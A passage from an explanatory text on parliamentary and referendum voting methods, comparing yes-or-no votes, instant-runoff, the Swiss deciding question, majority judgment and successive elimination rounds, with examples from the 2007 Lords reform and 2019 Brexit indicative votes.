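Yes-or-no votes resemble approval voting, since members may support any number of options. But approval voting has no majority threshold, so L could win in the town with only 39 approvals. A voter who withholds approval from her second choice therefore risks electing her last choice, whereas in a yes-or-no vote she risks no change.

A no vote also hurts a proposal more than a missing approval does. In the earlier example of two reforms, 31 voters are in R₁'s camp, 27 are in R₂'s and 42 prefer the status quo. On an approval ballot, each reform could lose 15 of its 58 supporters and still win. In a yes-or-no vote, each supporter who switches from yes to no lowers one total and raises the other, so eight switches turn a 58–42 win into a 50–50 tie, which is not a majority. If eight people in each camp vote against the other camp's reform, both reforms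 fail. Abstaining does half as much harm, so a tie would take 16 abstentions.

### Two winners in 2007

The government proposed IRV for its second attempt at Lords reform, arguing in its 2007 white paper that a ranked ballot would encourage members to vote for an option instead of against the others. MPs would have ranked up to seven options, and officials would have published each MP's ballot after the count.

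One proposed rule would have weakened IRV's protection against vote-splitting by eliminating all options tied for last place at once. Two versions of the same plan could then have been eliminated together, even if either would have won with the other's transfers.

Fox and Baston (2019) report in *Indicative Votes* that the government withdrew the ballot before it took place, after considerable opposition, and went back to yes-or-no votes. This time two options passed, 80% elected and fully elected. The fully elected option had the larger majority, but this does not show that MPs preferred it, because they could vote for both without saying which they liked better.

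*Silly games over Lords reform*, a column in Insurance Post, claimed that many MPs backed a fully elected chamber because they expected it never to happen. The column gave no evidence, but the procedure did allow opponents of reform to vote for an extreme option to compete with a moderate one, and still vote against the moderate one. The contrast with 2003 does not show that MPs had become more honest or more skilful, because the 2005 general election had changed the membership of the house.

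### The Swiss deciding question

Switzerland has a remedy for the problem of two winners. When parliament answers a citizens' initiative with a counter-proposal, voters get three questions:

1. Do you accept the initiative?
2. Do you accept the counter-proposal?
3. If both pass, which should come into force?

The third question matters only if both proposals pass. Voters may answer it even if they voted against both. Constitutional changes in Switzerland need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the country's member states, so one proposal could win the third question among voters and the other among cantons. In that case, officials add each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the proposal with the higher sum wins.

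Until 1987, Swiss voters could not vote yes on both proposals. Supporters of change had to split their votes, while opponents could vote no on both. In the example with two reforms, R₁ would have lost by 31 to 69 and R₂ by 27 to 73, although 58 voters preferred either one to the status quo. If voters can vote yes on both, each reform passes by 58 to 42 and the deciding question determines which takes effect.

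With two proposals and honest voters, the Swiss method always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the Condorcet winner is the status quo, both proposals fail. If it is one of the proposals, that proposal passes, and it wins the deciding question if the other passes too. IRV does not always choose the Condorcet winner. Suppose all 42 supporters of the status quo prefer R₂ to R₁. IRV eliminates R₂ and adopts R₁, but under the Swiss method both reforms pass and R₂ wins the deciding question by 69 to 31.

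Even with a deciding question, some voters have a reason to vote against their second choice. R₁'s supporters can see that they will lose the deciding question, so they may try to stop R₂ from passing. If eight of the 31 vote no to R₂, it fails, and R₁ passes alone by 58 to 42. R₂'s supporters have no such reason to vote against R₁ as long as they expect to win the deciding question. But if both camps expect to lose it, each may vote against the other's proposal and leave the status quo in place.

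The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, calls for referendum questions to be answered with yes, no or a blank vote in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007). It also allows parliament to put a counter-proposal to the people on the same day as a citizens' initiative. The first two Swiss questions fit this guidance exactly. The third is a choice between two texts, but it is still simpler than ranking a long list.

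### The Brexit votes of 2019

A deciding question doesn't help if no proposal passes, as happened when MPs voted on how Britain should leave the European Union. They had already rejected the government's agreement with the EU twice. On 25 March 2019, they voted by 329 to 302 to make time for votes on the alternatives. Nuffield College's *How MPs vote on Brexit is as important as what they vote* reports a warning from Iain McLean, who had studied the 2003 votes, that the wrong voting system could again lead MPs to reject every option.

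On 27 March MPs voted on eight options, including leaving without a deal, a customs union, a closer relationship called Common Market 2.0, a public vote to confirm any deal, and cancelling Brexit to avoid a no-deal exit. They could vote for or against each option or abstain. No option won more ayes than noes in that round or in a second one on 1 April. The first round was meant to produce a shortlist, according to the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit*. Observers had expected the second to use IRV or successive eliminations, but MPs kept the same method, and on 3 April they voted against a third round.

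David Klemperer, a researcher at the Constitution Society, blames strategic voting for much of the failure. Many MPs opposed or abstained on compromise options, hoping that only their own favourite would pass. The order of votes might explain the 2003 result, but it cannot explain this one because MPs voted on all the options at once.

Honest disagreement may explain part of it, though. Some MPs may have found every option but one unacceptable, and the totals do not distinguish them from MPs who voted strategically. Layla Moran, who voted only for the outcomes she considered ideal, said she could not rank compromises "equally with the outcomes I believe to be truly in the national interest". She wanted a ranked ballot and objected to treating a second choice like a first, which is not quite the same as trying to defeat the second choice.

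Another difficulty, Fox and Baston point out, was that the list mixed next steps, such as asking for more time, with final relationships with the EU. A public vote was compatible with several of the options. Under IRV, MPs would have had to rank options they might have wanted to combine, so the organisers would first have needed to split the list into separate decisions.

### Would a ranked ballot have broken the deadlock?

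The Institute for Government's *How to run indicative votes on Brexit* (2019) notes that Kenneth Clarke and Helen Goodman had proposed IRV in February 2019, modelled on the way MPs choose select committee chairs. Fox and Baston argue that IRV would have produced a single option with a majority in the last round, and that having several similar options would not have mattered much. They considered IRV or a full set of two-way votes the best way to choose the next step. But with seven options, two-way votes would have required up to 21 ballots.

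Their main objection to IRV is centre squeeze. Encompass' *A Brexit people's vote with a twist* gives an invented example of how it could have affected Brexit.

| First choice | Voters | Second choices |
|---|---|---|
| No Brexit | 38% | compromise 30%, hard Brexit 8% |
| Hard Brexit | 32% | compromise 25%, no Brexit 7% |
| Compromise deal | 30% | hard Brexit 20%, no Brexit 10% |

IRV eliminates the compromise, and hard Brexit wins by 52 to 48. Head-to-head, the compromise would have beaten hard Brexit by 60 to 40 and no Brexit by 55 to 45. Supporters of no Brexit could have prevented hard Brexit, their least-liked outcome, if a group of them equal to 3% of all voters had ranked the compromise first.

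Klemperer even says that IRV would not reduce the incentive to vote strategically. As a general claim, this conflicts with Eggers and Nowacki's survey evidence and Green-Armytage's simulations. It is more plausible for MPs, who know much about each other's views and have party managers to coordinate them. IRV would at least have let Moran support a compromise without reducing her favourite's chances.

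Klemperer prefers majority judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007. Each MP grades every option, for example as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or unacceptable, and may give several options the same grade. The option with the highest median grade wins. Ties are broken by removing one median grade at a time from each tied option until their medians differ. Klemperer argues that this method favours options with broad support and that honest grading is usually the best strategy.

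The library town example supports his claim. If every voter grades their first choice excellent, their second acceptable and their third unacceptable, L and M both have a median of acceptable, and S has a median of unacceptable. To break the tie, the count removes median grades from L and M. After six are removed from each, L's median drops to unacceptable (taking the lower of the two middle grades), so M wins. L's 39 supporters cannot change this result even if they all grade M unacceptable.

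But the method does not solve the problem that Klemperer blames for the Brexit failure. Suppose voters grade the two reforms on the same three-grade scale, and the 42 supporters of the status quo grade both "unacceptable". If everyone is honest, R₁ wins. R₂'s camp can make its own reform win by grading R₁ "unacceptable", and R₁'s camp can respond by doing the same to R₂. If both camps do this, all three options have a median grade of "unacceptable", and the status quo wins the tie-break because it has the most "excellent" grades.

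Majority judgment can also elect an option when a majority prefers another. Suppose one voter grades *x* good and *y* excellent, a second grades *x* poor and *y* acceptable, and a third grades *x* good and *y* poor. Then *x* wins because its median grade is good and *y*'s is only acceptable, although the first two voters prefer *y*.

### Elimination in separate rounds

Aidt and colleagues proposed a third method, which they call the Weakest Link after the television quiz show. In each round, every MP votes for one of the remaining options and the option with the fewest votes is eliminated, until only one is left. Similar methods are used to choose Olympic host cities. Under the Weakest Link, unlike IRV, voters can change their minds between rounds.

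A theorem by Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009) supports holding separate rounds. It shows that when voters are strategic, a large class of procedures that hold a new vote each round and eliminate one option at a time always elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one. The theorem assumes that strategic voters know one another's preferences, look ahead to later rounds and never cast a ballot when a different one would always serve them at least as well and sometimes better.

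To see why it works, start from the last round in the library town. With two options left, nobody gains by voting dishonestly.

| Out in the first round | Last round | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| L | M beats S by 67 to 33 | M |
| S | M beats L by 61 to 39 | M |
| M | L beats S by 53 to 47 | L |

The first round therefore decides only whether M or L wins. The 61 voters who prefer M to L should all vote for M. This includes the 33 whose favourite is the sports hall (S), because voting for S can only help to eliminate M and elect the library (L), which they like least. M then gets 61 votes, reaches the last round and wins.

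Six of the 33 are enough. If they join M's own 28 supporters, M has 34 of the 100 votes. L and S cannot both match that with the remaining 66, so M is safe whatever L's supporters do.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists. Let *w* be the Condorcet winner, and suppose that *w* wins whenever it survives the current round. If *w* is eliminated, voters can foresee that some other option, *y*, will win. A majority prefers *w* to *y*, so they vote for *w* now. An option with more than half of the votes cannot be last, so *w* survives this round and, by the same argument, every later one.

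IRV has the same sequence of eliminations but gives no such guarantee, because voters submit their whole rankings at the start. In separate rounds, a sports hall supporter knows that everyone will vote honestly in the last round, so she can be sure that M would beat L there. Under IRV, that contest depends on rankings that other people have already submitted, perhaps strategically. Ranking M first could make the sports hall lose when it would otherwise have won, so ranking S first is still reasonable. If everyone ranks honestly, the library wins, and no single voter can change that by changing their ranking. In a statement from the University of Cambridge before the Brexit votes, Aidt said that no standard one-shot method can ensure that the majority's choice wins when voters are strategic.

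### What if only some voters look ahead?

If nobody looks ahead, separate rounds give the same result as IRV with honest ballots. M is eliminated first and the library wins. Aidt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give a similar example.

If only one side looks ahead, separate rounds can do worse than IRV. Fox and Baston warn that successive ballots are more open to attempts to eliminate a strong rival. In the version of the town with first choices of L 37, M 32 and S 31, honest voters elect M under either method. To elect L under IRV, exactly two of L's supporters must cast push-over votes for S, and those ballots stay with S in the last round. In separate rounds, they can vote for S once and then return to L, so two, three or four of them can eliminate M, and L then beats S by 53 to 47. Two of S's supporters can block this by voting for M in the first round, but they have to anticipate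 it.

The case for separate rounds depends on how much foresight voters have. With three options, they need to know which one is the Condorcet winner and realise that it cannot lose the last round. With more options, they need more information and must reason further ahead. The laboratory evidence is discouraging even for two rounds, since moderate voters in Van der Straeten and colleagues' experiment seldom voted strategically when that meant abandoning a strong favourite. MPs have more experience and better information than the participants did, but on Lilico's account they misjudged one another badly in 2003.

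Aidt and colleagues describe a variant that Sabourian devised for a mixture of honest and strategic voters. In every round, voters rank all the remaining options, and the option that loses the most two-way contests is eliminated. If voters in the library town are honest, S loses to both rivals and is eliminated first, and M then beats L. The variant elects the Condorcet winner as long as strategic voters' preferences do not differ systematically from those of honest voters.

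A single Condorcet count would be quicker, but voters could bury a rival by ranking it lower than they really prefer it. In one example, two voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, A, C and two rank C, A, B. A beats both B and C head to head. If two of B's three supporters move A to last place, C appears to beat A by 4 to 3, which creates a cycle. If Borda scores are then used to break the cycle, B wins with 15 points to A's 14 and C's 13.

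When voters' true preferences form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner to elect. The Weakest Link with strategic voters still elects a member of the top cycle, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. It therefore avoids an option that would lose to all the others.

The winner of the last round has beaten only one rival in that round, and a majority may still prefer no change. Aidt and colleagues suggest that the Commons use the rounds to find a preferred option and then hold its usual vote to accept or reject it. But this final vote gives opponents of change a reason to help a weak proposal through the earlier rounds, as the supporters of a closed swimming pool could do when the status quo came last.

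A parliament can easily hold the three ballots that four options require, but in a referendum each round means another national vote. Aidt and colleagues suggest that a referendum could drop several options at once and finish in two rounds, which they consider imperfect but better than a single round.
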